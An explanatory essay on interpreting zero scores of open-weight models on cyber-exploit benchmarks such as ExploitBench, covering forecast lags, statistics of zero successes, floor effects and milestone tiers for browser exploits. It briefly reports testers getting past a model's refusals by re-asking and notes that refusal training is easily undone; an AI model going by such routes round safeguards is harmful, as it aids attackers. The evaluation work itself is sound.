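# What a Zero Score for Open-Weight Models Implies About When They Will Catch Up

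## The question and the background it needs

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and the public can use it only through the developer's service or not at all. The best closed models have so far been more capable than the best open-weight ones. As a result, evaluators who test both kinds for dangerous abilities sometimes find that a new closed model can do something alarming, such as write a working attack on a web browser, while every open-weight model tested scores zero.

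A software company deciding how fast to clear its backlog of old bugs needs to know how many months open-weight models will stay behind, and so does a government deciding whether to step in. A zero score alone doesn't give that figure. Estimating it requires knowing what the test required, how hard the testers tried, and how quickly open-weight developers have closed earlier gaps.

### Weights and services

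A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model responds to any input. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer "open-weight" to "open-source" because many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but can't rebuild it. The missing parts hardly matter for misuse, because anyone who holds the weights can run the model on private hardware and change what it will do by training it further (fine-tuning).

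The developer of a closed model can monitor, restrict or withdraw access to it. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic opened its Claude Fable 5 to general use. Separate AI systems called classifiers check incoming requests, and when a request looks like attack work, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days to look for misuse spread over many requests. It gave Claude Mythos 5, a version with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Within days of the launch Anthropic suspended both models because of an export control directive from the US Department of Commerce, and it restored customer access to Fable 5 on 1 July, as *Fable’s Return and Fallout* recounts.

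None of this works on a model whose weights are public. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for hacking ability, explains that monitoring, classifiers and user bans all require control over access. Developers also can't recall weights that others have already copied. They can still train the model to refuse, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI's testers got past the refusals of the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro without undoing its training, by asking again a few times. Licences don't help much either. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence explicitly forbade. When the Chinese developer Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it acknowledged that it would have no control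 over how people modified or used the model once the weights were out, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### How a test arrives at zero

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. Its designers pick the tasks, the number of attempts, a budget for each attempt and a rule for what counts as success. A zero score means the model succeeded at none of the tasks under those choices, and the same model can score above zero under different ones.

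*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 known bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each bug, the model gets the vulnerable source code, a short description, the patch that fixed the problem and a set of ordinary programming tools. It must turn the bug into an attack within 300 turns, each made up of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley capped turns because a cap on money would penalise models whose makers charge more, and a cap on time would penalise models whose provider was slow that day. A program then checks the attempt against 16 milestones, with no human or AI judge. The milestones range from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run code of their own choosing inside the target.

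Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public, reached the final milestone on 18 of the 41 bugs. Eight publicly available models took the same test under the same conditions, and all eight scored zero on that milestone. Lee and Brumley then changed the harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, manages its memory and runs it through a task. They ran one of the eight, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's own command-line program instead of their plain harness, and the same model completed one bug.

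More attempts help too. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) counted 21 bugs on which Mythos Preview succeeded across the standard runs and a second set in which the harness prompted it to make better use of its turns. The success rule can matter even more. The team, who work at Anthropic, also report results from ExploitGym, a set of 898 vulnerabilities with a two-hour limit per attempt. Mythos Preview broke into 226 targets, but only 157 count if the model has to use the intended bug. For Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, the same rule cuts 36 successes to 15. A weaker model could plausibly have a handful of successes under the loose rule and none under the strict one.

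Whether an open-weight model scores zero probably depends most on the choice of tasks. For its July comparison, AISI used 70 short hacking tasks from its full suite of 96, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. The tasks range from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that require ten years of security experience. A leading open-weight model will never score zero on that range of tasks. Zeros occur on tests made up entirely of very hard tasks, which people build when the old tests have become too easy for a new closed model.

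### Three questions that sound like one

Suppose a closed model completes 18 tasks out of 41 and the best open-weight model completes none. "How far behind are the open models?" could then mean any of these:

1. How far below a first success are open-weight models today?
2. When will one of them complete its first task?
3. When will one of them complete 18?

A model that scores zero could be close to success or far from it. A model that gets stuck one milestone short on thirty bugs and a model that never finds the faulty code both score zero. The first-success date is the day an open-weight model first scores above zero. A single exploit for the easiest bug in the set is enough. The matching date is the day an open-weight model equals the score of the closed model that set the level. It might come many months after the first success, or on the same day if a developer skips the intermediate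 stages and publishes one much stronger model. A browser maker should probably watch for the first success, because one reliable exploit for a popular browser can do plenty of damage. A government worried about cheap, routine exploit-writing by people with no training has more reason to watch for the match.

Neither date depends on open-weight models catching up in general. The closed frontier, the best performance any closed model has reached by a given date, keeps advancing while open-weight models follow. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI had matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Mythos 5 dated from June, and by December Anthropic had stronger models. So open-weight models can trail the frontier forever and still pass every fixed level of danger, which means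 that a steady gap should not reassure someone worried about a particular ability.

This is also why published figures for the gap don't answer the question directly. AISI's figure, from July 2026, is 4 to 7 months. Barry's October estimate for the research institute Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is 6 to 7 months. Both are backward lags, which measure how long ago closed models were at the level the best open-weight model has now. Interpreting a zero requires the forward lag, which is the time from when a closed model first reaches a level until an open-weight model does. That interval hasn't ended yet for the newest level.

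### What the interval is for

AISI describes the gap as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before the same ability is available to everyone without safeguards. Anthropic built *Project Glasswing* (2026) on this idea, giving Mythos Preview to a group of large technology companies and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reports that the programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Each still needed a fix, which users then had to install, so a forecast that is wrong by three months can matter.

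A forecast of when open-weight models will catch up can be wrong in either direction. If defenders expect to have two years and get five months, they leave vulnerabilities unfixed. If a government expects a catastrophe next month and restricts open-weight releases, people lose models that they can run privately and adapt to their own work, including defence. Axios reports that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models, because guardrails stopped American frontier models from helping.

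Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that the interval matters as much as Anthropic suggests. In autumn 2026 he argued that if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no step change. After a run of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert (2026) revisited the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and largely kept it, though he admitted he was nervous about it. One of his reasons is that an exploit is only one step in an attack. A criminal with a working exploit for Firefox still has to get people to visit the website that carries it. That seems right, and if Lambert's broader view holds, a bad forecast would do less harm than Anthropic fears, though an accurate one would be just as hard to make.

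### When the clock starts and stops

On 22 May 2026 Cheng and colleagues wrote that they expected Mythos-level models to "become widely available in the next 6-12 months". Eighteen days later Anthropic put Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, on general sale. That fulfilled the forecast only if "widely available" covers a model that passes hacking requests to a weaker one. Disagreements about how long open-weight models take to catch up are often about dates like these.

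GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues treat as similar in capability to Mythos Preview, is a convenient example. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Barry's figure suggests a less favorable comparison, but the arithmetic is the same either way. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, which points to a release on 28 August.

| Start of the count | To Z.ai's announcement | To the planned release of the weights |
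|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, 7 April | 129 days | 143 days |
| Anthropic opens Fable 5 to the public, 9 June | 66 days | 80 days |

For the same two developers and the same ability, the measured gap ranges from about two months to nearly five, depending on which dates are compared. Even 7 April is a little late as a starting point, since Anthropic's partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. Epoch AI warns that closed labs do not always release their most capable models, so its own estimates may understate the true gap.

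The lag is often measured from public access to public weights because anyone can check both dates. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures it this way on a general index of ability, and finds that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. The lag grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared in the meantime.

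Preparation time is best measured from the day defenders first get the closed model to the day the weights are public. In the GLM-5.3 example, that is 143 days plus the several weeks Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview before the announcement. The June date is a poor starting point here because the model the public got then had its hacking ability blocked. The August announcement is a poor end point because only Z.ai's chosen security partners had access for those two weeks, under controls. Measuring how fast open-weight developers can reproduce a technical advance requires an earlier starting point, the first sign that the closed model had the capability, and that date will be partly a guess.

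### Two ways to misread a zero

A zero alone, even against a score of eighteen, is no reason to think open-weight models will take years to catch up. A person who has never managed something is usually a long way from doing it routinely, but models don't seem to progress like that. Cheng and colleagues write that the strongest models of February 2026 could barely develop exploits even in simulated settings with most defences switched off. By April, Mythos Preview was building complete exploits against widely used software. Closed models made that progress in about two months, though open-weight developers may well be slower.

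A model that fails at 41 bugs, with 300 turns for each, gives some evidence about its chances on the next one, and the strength of that evidence is partly a matter of arithmetic. The opposite reading is that a zero means nothing, because the tests are arbitrary, the testers rarely try very hard, and open-weight models always arrive about half a year later anyway. On that reading, one could ignore the score and add six months to the closed model's date. The disappearance of GPT-5.5's zero gives this some support, but AISI declined to make that projection from its own numbers. Its July estimate rested on open-weight models matching closed ones from February or earlier, and AISI said the result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the larger jumps of April.

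## What zero successes can and cannot show about ability

Suppose that a model has the same chance p of succeeding at every attempt, and that no attempt influences another. The chance of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which a run of n failures would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

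which is close to 3/n once n is above 30 or so. After 10 failed runs the limit is 26%. After one failure at each of 41 tasks, the number in ExploitBench, it is 7%, and after 123 failed attempts it is 2.4%. So a model that has just failed at all 41 bugs could still be one that exploits about one bug in fourteen. Anyone who wants 99% confidence has to use 4.6/n instead of 3/n, which puts the limit for 41 tasks at about 11%.

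Ordinary error bars hide this. The textbook standard error of a success rate is √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed rate and n is the number of attempts. When r = 0, the standard error is zero however few attempts there were. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that this wrongly suggests certainty. They recommend either the Wilson interval, which works well near zero, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. For 41 failures, both put the upper limit between 8% and 9%, a little above 7% because they are two-sided and leave only about 2.5% above the limit. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for AI agents even when there are only three runs. Three failures give an upper limit of 56%, so a tester learns very little from them.

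### Three attempts at 41 tasks

If a model fails all three attempts at each of the 41 tasks, that makes 123 failures. But a model that has failed a task once will usually fail it again, so the second and third attempts add much less information than new tasks would. The 2.4% upper bound on the success rate is therefore too low, because it treats all 123 attempts as independent.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a small coding agent that succeeded in 19.5% of its runs. If the agent had had the same 19.5% chance on each of the 128 tasks, about 23 tasks would have gone unsolved in all eight runs, but 83 did. Zhao (2026),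 in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a similar finding from Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reanalysed data from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In those data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

The intraclass correlation measures how alike repeated runs of a task are. It is 0 when two runs of one task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 when every repeat gives the same result. Zhou and colleagues measured a median of 0.744. With R runs per task and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the score is 1 + (R − 1)ρ times what independent runs would give. For three runs that factor is about 2.5, so 123 attempts carry roughly as much information as 49 independent ones, and the upper limit on the success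 rate is about 6%. That is much closer to the 7% from single attempts than to the 2.4% from treating all 123 as independent. The 6% is rough, partly because Zhou and colleagues ran their models with little randomness in the output, which makes repeats more alike. A tester whose runs all fail also can't measure the correlation from those runs, and has to take it from another test.

Three failed attempts at one bug are good evidence about that bug but poor evidence about others, and someone worried about attacks on software in general mostly cares about bugs that aren't in the test. Zhou and colleagues found that treating all runs as independent makes the error bars about twice as wide as they should be for the problems in the test, and about half as wide as they should be for new problems. Even 41 is probably too high a count of independent tests for ExploitBench, since all its bugs come from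 the same program.

Pooling several models creates a similar problem. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models five attempts each at long office-style tasks that required a series of calls to online services. On 18 of the 226 multi-part tasks, every model failed every time. That makes 95 failures per task, for which the simple formula gives a limit of 3%. Wan and colleagues instead count each model once, which gives an upper limit of 14.6% on a model's chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The 19 models came from only about seven independent training pipelines, and counting pipelines instead of models raises the limit to 34.8%. By the same arithmetic, if eight open-weight models all score zero on a test, the chance that a ninth model of similar quality would score above zero could still be as high as 31%, and the next open-weight release will probably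 be better than the last eight.

A task that no model passes may also be faulty. In all 18 of Wan and colleagues' cases, the grader checked steps that the instructions did not mention. A prepared solution did pass, so the tasks were possible, but Wan and colleagues leave open whether the failures were due to the instructions or the models. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview exploited 21 bugs across its two sets of runs, which shows that a model can pass those tasks. It never exploited the other 20, so failing at those does not distinguish open-weight models from the closed frontier. If an open-weight model exploits none of the 21, the upper limit on its success rate for them is 13%.

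### What a small rate is worth to someone who can retry

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100. Even 123 independent failures can't rule out a 2.4% success rate, which would give a 91% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

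A test must be much larger than one might expect before a score of zero is reassuring about an attacker who can try many times. Ruling out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence takes 299 failures in a row. Showing with the same confidence that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts takes about 5,800. Reaching that number on ExploitGym's 898 vulnerabilities would take six or seven attempts at each, and those attempts would not be independent.

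This matters only if an attacker can retry with little expense or risk. An attacker who tries exploits on a private copy of a browser pays only for computing, and a crash alerts nobody. Inside a company's live network, a failed attempt may set off an alarm or break something the attacker needs. Wan and colleagues make a similar point about agents whose actions change real systems, which also can't retry without consequences.

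An average success rate of 1% could mean that the model has a 1% chance at every bug, or that it always succeeds at one bug in a hundred and never at the rest. If an attacker makes a hundred attempts at one randomly chosen bug, at least one will succeed 63% of the time in the first case and 1% of the time in the second. If the attacker can instead try a hundred different bugs, the chance is 63% in both cases, so concentrated ability does little to protect a browser with many unfixed bugs.

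Real benchmarks fall in between, and the hardest tasks determine how much retrying helps. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that for any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of that chance across a benchmark can shrink much more slowly, because some problems have success rates so close to zero that even thousands of attempts rarely solve them.

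It is hard to tell from a few runs how many such problems there are. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n runs per task determine only the averages, across tasks, of the success rate p and its powers up to p^n. Many different spreads of difficulty share those averages, and adding tasks does not help distinguish them. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) derives limits on the share of a benchmark's problems that a model could solve given enough tries. The lower limit is roughly the share it has solved at least once. The upper limit is close to 100% whenever some problems remain unsolved, because an unsolved problem may still have a tiny success rate. A model that scored zero might therefore be able to solve anywhere from none of the tasks to nearly all of them.

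*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses between 1 and 100 attempts per task to predict the success rate at up to 1,000 attempts, and checks the predictions against 10,000 held-out attempts. Any such prediction has to assume something about how success rates are distributed among the hardest tasks. That may be reasonable when there are some successes to fit, but a zero score doesn't provide any.

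### The floor effect

A success rate depends on the test as well as the model. To separate the two, testers borrow a formula from educational testing, where it belongs to a family called item response models:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the chance that the model succeeds at the task, θ is the model's ability, and b is the task's difficulty on the same scale. P is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and the slope a sets how sharply P rises with ability around that point. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits a curve of this form to scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale of model ability.

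The table works the formula out for a slope of 1 and a test of 41 equally hard, independent tasks.

| Ability minus difficulty (θ − b) | Chance of success per task | Expected successes in 41 | Chance of a zero score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20.5 | practically none |
| −2 | 12% | 4.9 | 0.5% |
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.7 | 48% |
| −6 | 0.25% | 0.1 | 90% |
| −8 | 0.03% | 0.01 | 99% |
| −10 | 0.005% | 0.002 | 99.8% |

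The gap in ability between a model at −10 and one at −6 is the same as the gap between a model at −4 and one that solves half the test. Yet the models at −10 and −6 will almost always both score zero, which is called the floor effect. Ho and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on it, although GPT-2 is much more capable.

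Under the formula, a success rate below the binomial limit of 7% means an ability below b − 2.6/a. A zero sets no lower limit on ability, because any lower ability would fit a zero at least as well.

From bottom to top, the rows of the table can also represent successive models from a developer whose models improve by two units each generation. The expected number of successes rises from 0.002 to 0.01, 0.1, 0.7, 4.9 and 20.5. Ability improves steadily, but the score stays at zero for three or four generations and then reaches half the test by the sixth. Someone who sees only the zeros can't tell whether the next model is the one at −8 or the one at −4.

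Statisticians call a measurement like this censored. If a kitchen scale shows nothing below five grams, a blank reading means "under five grams", and recording it as "no weight" will make later sums wrong. Treating a zero score as zero ability distorts a trend in the same way. A line through three zeros in a row is flat and predicts that the models will never succeed, but the scores are equally compatible with fast progress at levels too low for the test to detect. A proper fit treats each zero as an upper limit on ability, by weighting every possible ability by how likely it would be to produce a zero.

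The lower limit has to come from other evidence, usually easier tests on which the model does score. Ho and colleagues put many benchmarks on one scale for this reason. Their method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, but they show that this doesn't always hold. Several Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. An open-weight model that does well on general tests could likewise be weak at exploits, or the reverse.

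The difficulty b also has to be estimated, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates it for the newest and hardest benchmarks, because nearly all the scores on those come from the flat bottom of the curve. If so, models that score zero are closer to success than estimated. The time a task takes a human expert is an imperfect substitute for b. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

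Slopes differ too. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits the formula to eight safety benchmarks and finds that the slope, a, varies by roughly a factor of ten within each of them. For a model six units below the difficulty, the chance of success is 4.7% with a slope of 0.5 and 0.0006% with a slope of 2. A model can therefore score zero on a steep test even when its ability is close to the level needed to succeed. Those benchmarks measure whether models respond safely to prompts, so the amount of variation may be different for exploit tasks, but 41 browser bugs are unlikely to all have the same slope.

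### Why long tasks make the floor worse

Suppose a task has 32 steps, the model must get every one right, and each step succeeds independently. The chance of finishing is then the per-step reliability raised to the 32nd power:

- 80% per step gives 0.08%
- 90% gives about 3%
- 95% gives 19%
- 98% gives 52%

On 41 such tasks, the 80% model would score zero 97% of the time, while the 95% model would average about eight successes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) instead calculates the longest task that a model completes with a given probability. At 98% accuracy per step, a model finishes 34-step tasks half the time. At 99%, that length rises to just under 69 steps. Halving an already small error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can handle, so an improvement that looks minor on a short test can raise the score on a long one above zero.

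The independence assumption fails in several ways, which don't all bias the estimate in the same direction. Models sometimes correct their own mistakes, which raises the real success rate above the formula's. Success at different steps also tends to be correlated. Wan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of subtasks attempted individually. If the steps were independent, it would complete 35% of chains of 20 subtasks, but it completed 72.7%. They think part of the difference comes from their grading, which doesn't recheck every intermediate step, and part from real competence, since a model that completes the start of a chain usually completes the rest.

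Zhao found an effect in the opposite direction. He gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds the next. The model got all 24 steps of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 runs, but only 573 of 800 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task. Most of the drop seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Reliability measured on short exercises can therefore overstate how well a model will do in a long attack.

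Researchers have also disagreed over whether an agent's risk of failure stays constant during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that it does, which would give each agent a half-life like a radioactive atom's. Ord has since withdrawn the idea and concluded that the risk falls with time. Zhao shows that the data behind both views aren't enough to tell which is right. If every task had a constant risk but some were riskier than others, the riskier ones would tend to end early, and the average risk among those still running would fall anyway. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption without much empirical support, and suggests that runs tend either to go fine or to go completely wrong.

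The worst case for a forecast is probably a single step that the model can't do at all. A model that performs 31 steps perfectly but always fails the remaining one has an average reliability of 97%, for which the formula predicts a 36% success rate. It will actually score zero until it learns that step, and then it will succeed every time.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

This possibility is part of an older dispute. In 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and performance jumps from random guessing to well above it beyond some size. Multi-step reasoning was one example. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the abruptness came from the researchers' choice of metric. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, scores that counted only exactly right answers jumped, while the probability that the same models gave to each correct piece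 of the answer rose smoothly. Similarly, in the 32-step calculation, the score goes from almost nothing to half as the reliability of each step climbs steadily from 80% to 98%.

Wei and colleagues had a reasonable answer. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their clarification that many abilities do arise smoothly with scale, and that they used "emergent" only for those that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. The two groups were partly arguing about different things. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that researchers could find a smooth quantity once they knew what to look for, but that doesn't mean anyone would have found it beforehand.

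More recent experiments suggest that some of the jumps are real. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studies small language models of five sizes, with ten training runs at each size that differ only in their random starting values. Earlier work had found that models of the same size tend either to solve a task reliably or to fail it completely, depending on their starting values, and that larger models succeed more often. The new experiments link sudden gains during training to the moment when a model learns which parts of its input to attend to. The average over many runs can therefore rise smoothly even though each run jumps.

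If something like this holds for large models, the first open-weight success at a hard task depends partly on luck, and each additional developer adds another chance of success. The largest model in the study had 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the study is weak evidence about exploit-writing.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument also does little to show that the danger grows gradually. An exploit that is nine-tenths finished doesn't give an attacker access, so the all-or-nothing score measures what matters to an attacker. The argument matters to forecasters because it gives them a reason to look for an underlying measure that changes before the score does.

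### Forecasting from below the floor

Developers can predict a model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fairly well from the computing power used to train it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews attempts to extend this to task scores and finds the results noisier and less reliable. Some methods predict loss from computing power, then use the loss to predict the task score. Others pick out groups of tasks that behave predictably, or use fine-tuning to bring out an ability early.

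*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes that the chance q of success on one attempt is about exp(−A/C^α), where C is the computing power used in training and A and α are constants that the forecaster fits to data. Under this formula, q is never exactly zero. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts and α is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, ten times the computing power would raise its success rate to about 11%.

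A tester needs to see a few successes to use a formula like this, so repeated attempts become useful again. When the expected number of successes is well below one, the chance of seeing any in k attempts is close to kq. If q were 0.05%, ten thousand attempts at one task would produce about five successes. Testers can run that many attempts on open-weight models without asking a developer's permission. Thousands of attempts at the few easiest tasks would probably be more useful here than three at every task, even though the tester would learn little about the rest of the test.

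However, developers change more than computing power between releases. *Prescriptive Scaling* notes that post-training, which covers everything a developer does after the initial run on text, can shift task scores substantially even when the computing power used for that run stays the same. A curve fitted to one developer's earlier models could therefore mispredict the next model's score by a wide margin.

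*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) comes closest to a prediction made while the score is still zero. It forecasts when a capability will appear in individual training runs of small models, gives a range for each, and tests the method on runs whose outcome was hidden. The paper acknowledges that the method may not transfer to the largest models. Its forecasts rely on a precursor, a change inside the model that reliably comes before the capability, and nobody has identified one for most capabilities that worry evaluators. Large developers also train each model only once, so they have no comparison runs in which the capability failed to appear. Exploit-writing may be easier to forecast than most dangerous capabilities, because an attack has intermediate stages that a program can check.

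## What partial-credit tests show beneath a zero

A partial-credit score counts the steps a model completes toward success, so it can show differences between models that all score zero on a pass-or-fail test. ExploitBench uses this kind of scoring. In the results Lee and Brumley published in May 2026, none of the three open-weight models produced a full exploit.

### The steps to a working exploit

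Lee and Brumley group their 16 milestones into five tiers, from easiest to hardest:

- Coverage: the model writes a program that makes V8 run the faulty code.
- Triggering: the program sets off the bug, usually by crashing the vulnerable version of V8 but not the repaired one.
- Engine-level primitives: the model turns the bug into a dependable operation, called a primitive, such as reading or changing a chosen piece of memory. It works only inside the V8 sandbox, a walled-off area of memory meant to contain the damage from bugs.
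- General primitives: the model can do the same kind of thing outside the sandbox.
- Control: the model takes over what V8 does next, and finally runs code of its own choosing.

In a post for the security company Bugcrowd, Brumley writes that people typically need years of specialised training to get from triggering a bug to taking full control. Security teams usually file a crash as an ordinary bug, but they want to patch a bug immediately if it has a full exploit.

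Models don't fully earn their credit at the two lowest tiers, because the patch shows them where the faulty code is, and many patches come with a test that triggers the bug. But the triggering count can also be too low, because bugs in V8's JavaScript compiler often do damage without causing a crash, and the automatic checks miss that damage.

Credit for primitives is much harder to get by luck or copying. The grader runs each submission three times, each with a different memory layout, and gives credit only if all three runs work. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address, and none earned credit by doing so.

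Epoch AI charts ExploitBench by the average share of the 16 milestones that a model reaches. This average can mislead, because a model that reached all five milestones in the two lowest tiers on every bug, and no others, would score 31% without building a single primitive. The counts for each tier are more informative.

### What the three open-weight models did

The table gives the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model reached a tier in at least one of three runs. The first figure in each cell comes from the standard runs and the second from runs in which the harness coached the model.

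| Model | Triggered the bug | Engine-level primitive | Past the sandbox | Full code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (closed, unreleased) | 37 / 38 | 35 / 37 | 21 / 27 | 18 / 16 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 27 / 32 | 13 / 22 | 2 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 23 / 11 | 16 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (closed) | 24 / 27 | 12 / 12 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 21 / 21 | 10 / 9 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
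| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 5 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GLM 5.1 (open-weight) | 13 / 16 | 3 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 16 / 21 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 (open-weight) | 6 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

In the standard runs, every model reached the faulty code on at least 38 bugs. The three open-weight models differed considerably in how far they got beyond that. Kimi K2.6 triggered 16 bugs and GLM 5.1 triggered 13, but only GLM built an engine-level primitive, on three bugs. MiniMax M2.7 triggered six. GLM's lead over Kimi is small, since its primitives came from only four of its 123 runs.

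All five publicly available closed models also scored zero in the last column in the standard runs, so those zeros don't distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. Only Mythos Preview scored above zero. Haiku 4.5, a small closed model, triggered fewer bugs than any of the open-weight models.

Open-weight models trailed the larger public closed models one tier lower, at building engine-level primitives. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 each built these on between 10 and 16 bugs, while the three open-weight models did so on three, none and none. So the open-weight models faced two barriers to a full exploit, because they rarely turned a crash into a primitive and never got past the sandbox. The larger public closed models often cleared the first barrier but nearly always got stuck at the second.

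Public models made the most progress on bugs in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. Lee and Brumley think these bugs are easier because the relevant code is all in one place and the route to a primitive is short and well documented. Compiler bugs require a model to keep track of several rounds of code optimisation and their timing, and no public model built a primitive from one. Of Mythos Preview's 18 full exploits, six used WebAssembly bugs, three used compiler-related bugs and nine used bugs from an older set. An open-weight model's first success would therefore probably be on a WebAssembly bug, and it wouldn't mean that the model could exploit other kinds of bug.

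### Coaching and vendor software

In Lee and Brumley's coached runs, the harness prompted the model after fifty turns without a submission, when three-quarters of the turns had been used, and whenever the model stopped early. Kimi K2.6 achieved engine-level primitives on three bugs with coaching and none without it. If coaching made no difference, all three successes would fall in the coached runs one time in eight, so this result alone is weak evidence that coaching helps. Kimi also triggered five more bugs with coaching, which makes a real effect more likely. GLM 5.1 achieved engine-level primitives on three bugs both with and without coaching.

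Coaching didn't help every model. GPT-5.5 went from 13 bugs to 22 at the engine tier, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, and connection failures cut its runs short about three times as often. Mythos Preview got past the sandbox more often but completed slightly fewer exploits. No public model reached full code execution through coaching.

In the standard runs, GPT-5.5's pass-or-fail score was zero, but it earned every milestone except the last on one WebAssembly bug. It then exploited that bug fully in OpenAI's own command-line program. This was its one full exploit, and it came on turn 165 of a run that cost $17.80. The partial credit was a good guide here, since changing the software was enough for GPT-5.5 to complete the last step. A week after the paper, Cheng and colleagues noted that the public leaderboard gave GPT-5.5 two full exploits, both with OpenAI's software. Lee and Brumley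 did not run any open-weight model in software built for it.

### An easier test with a score above zero

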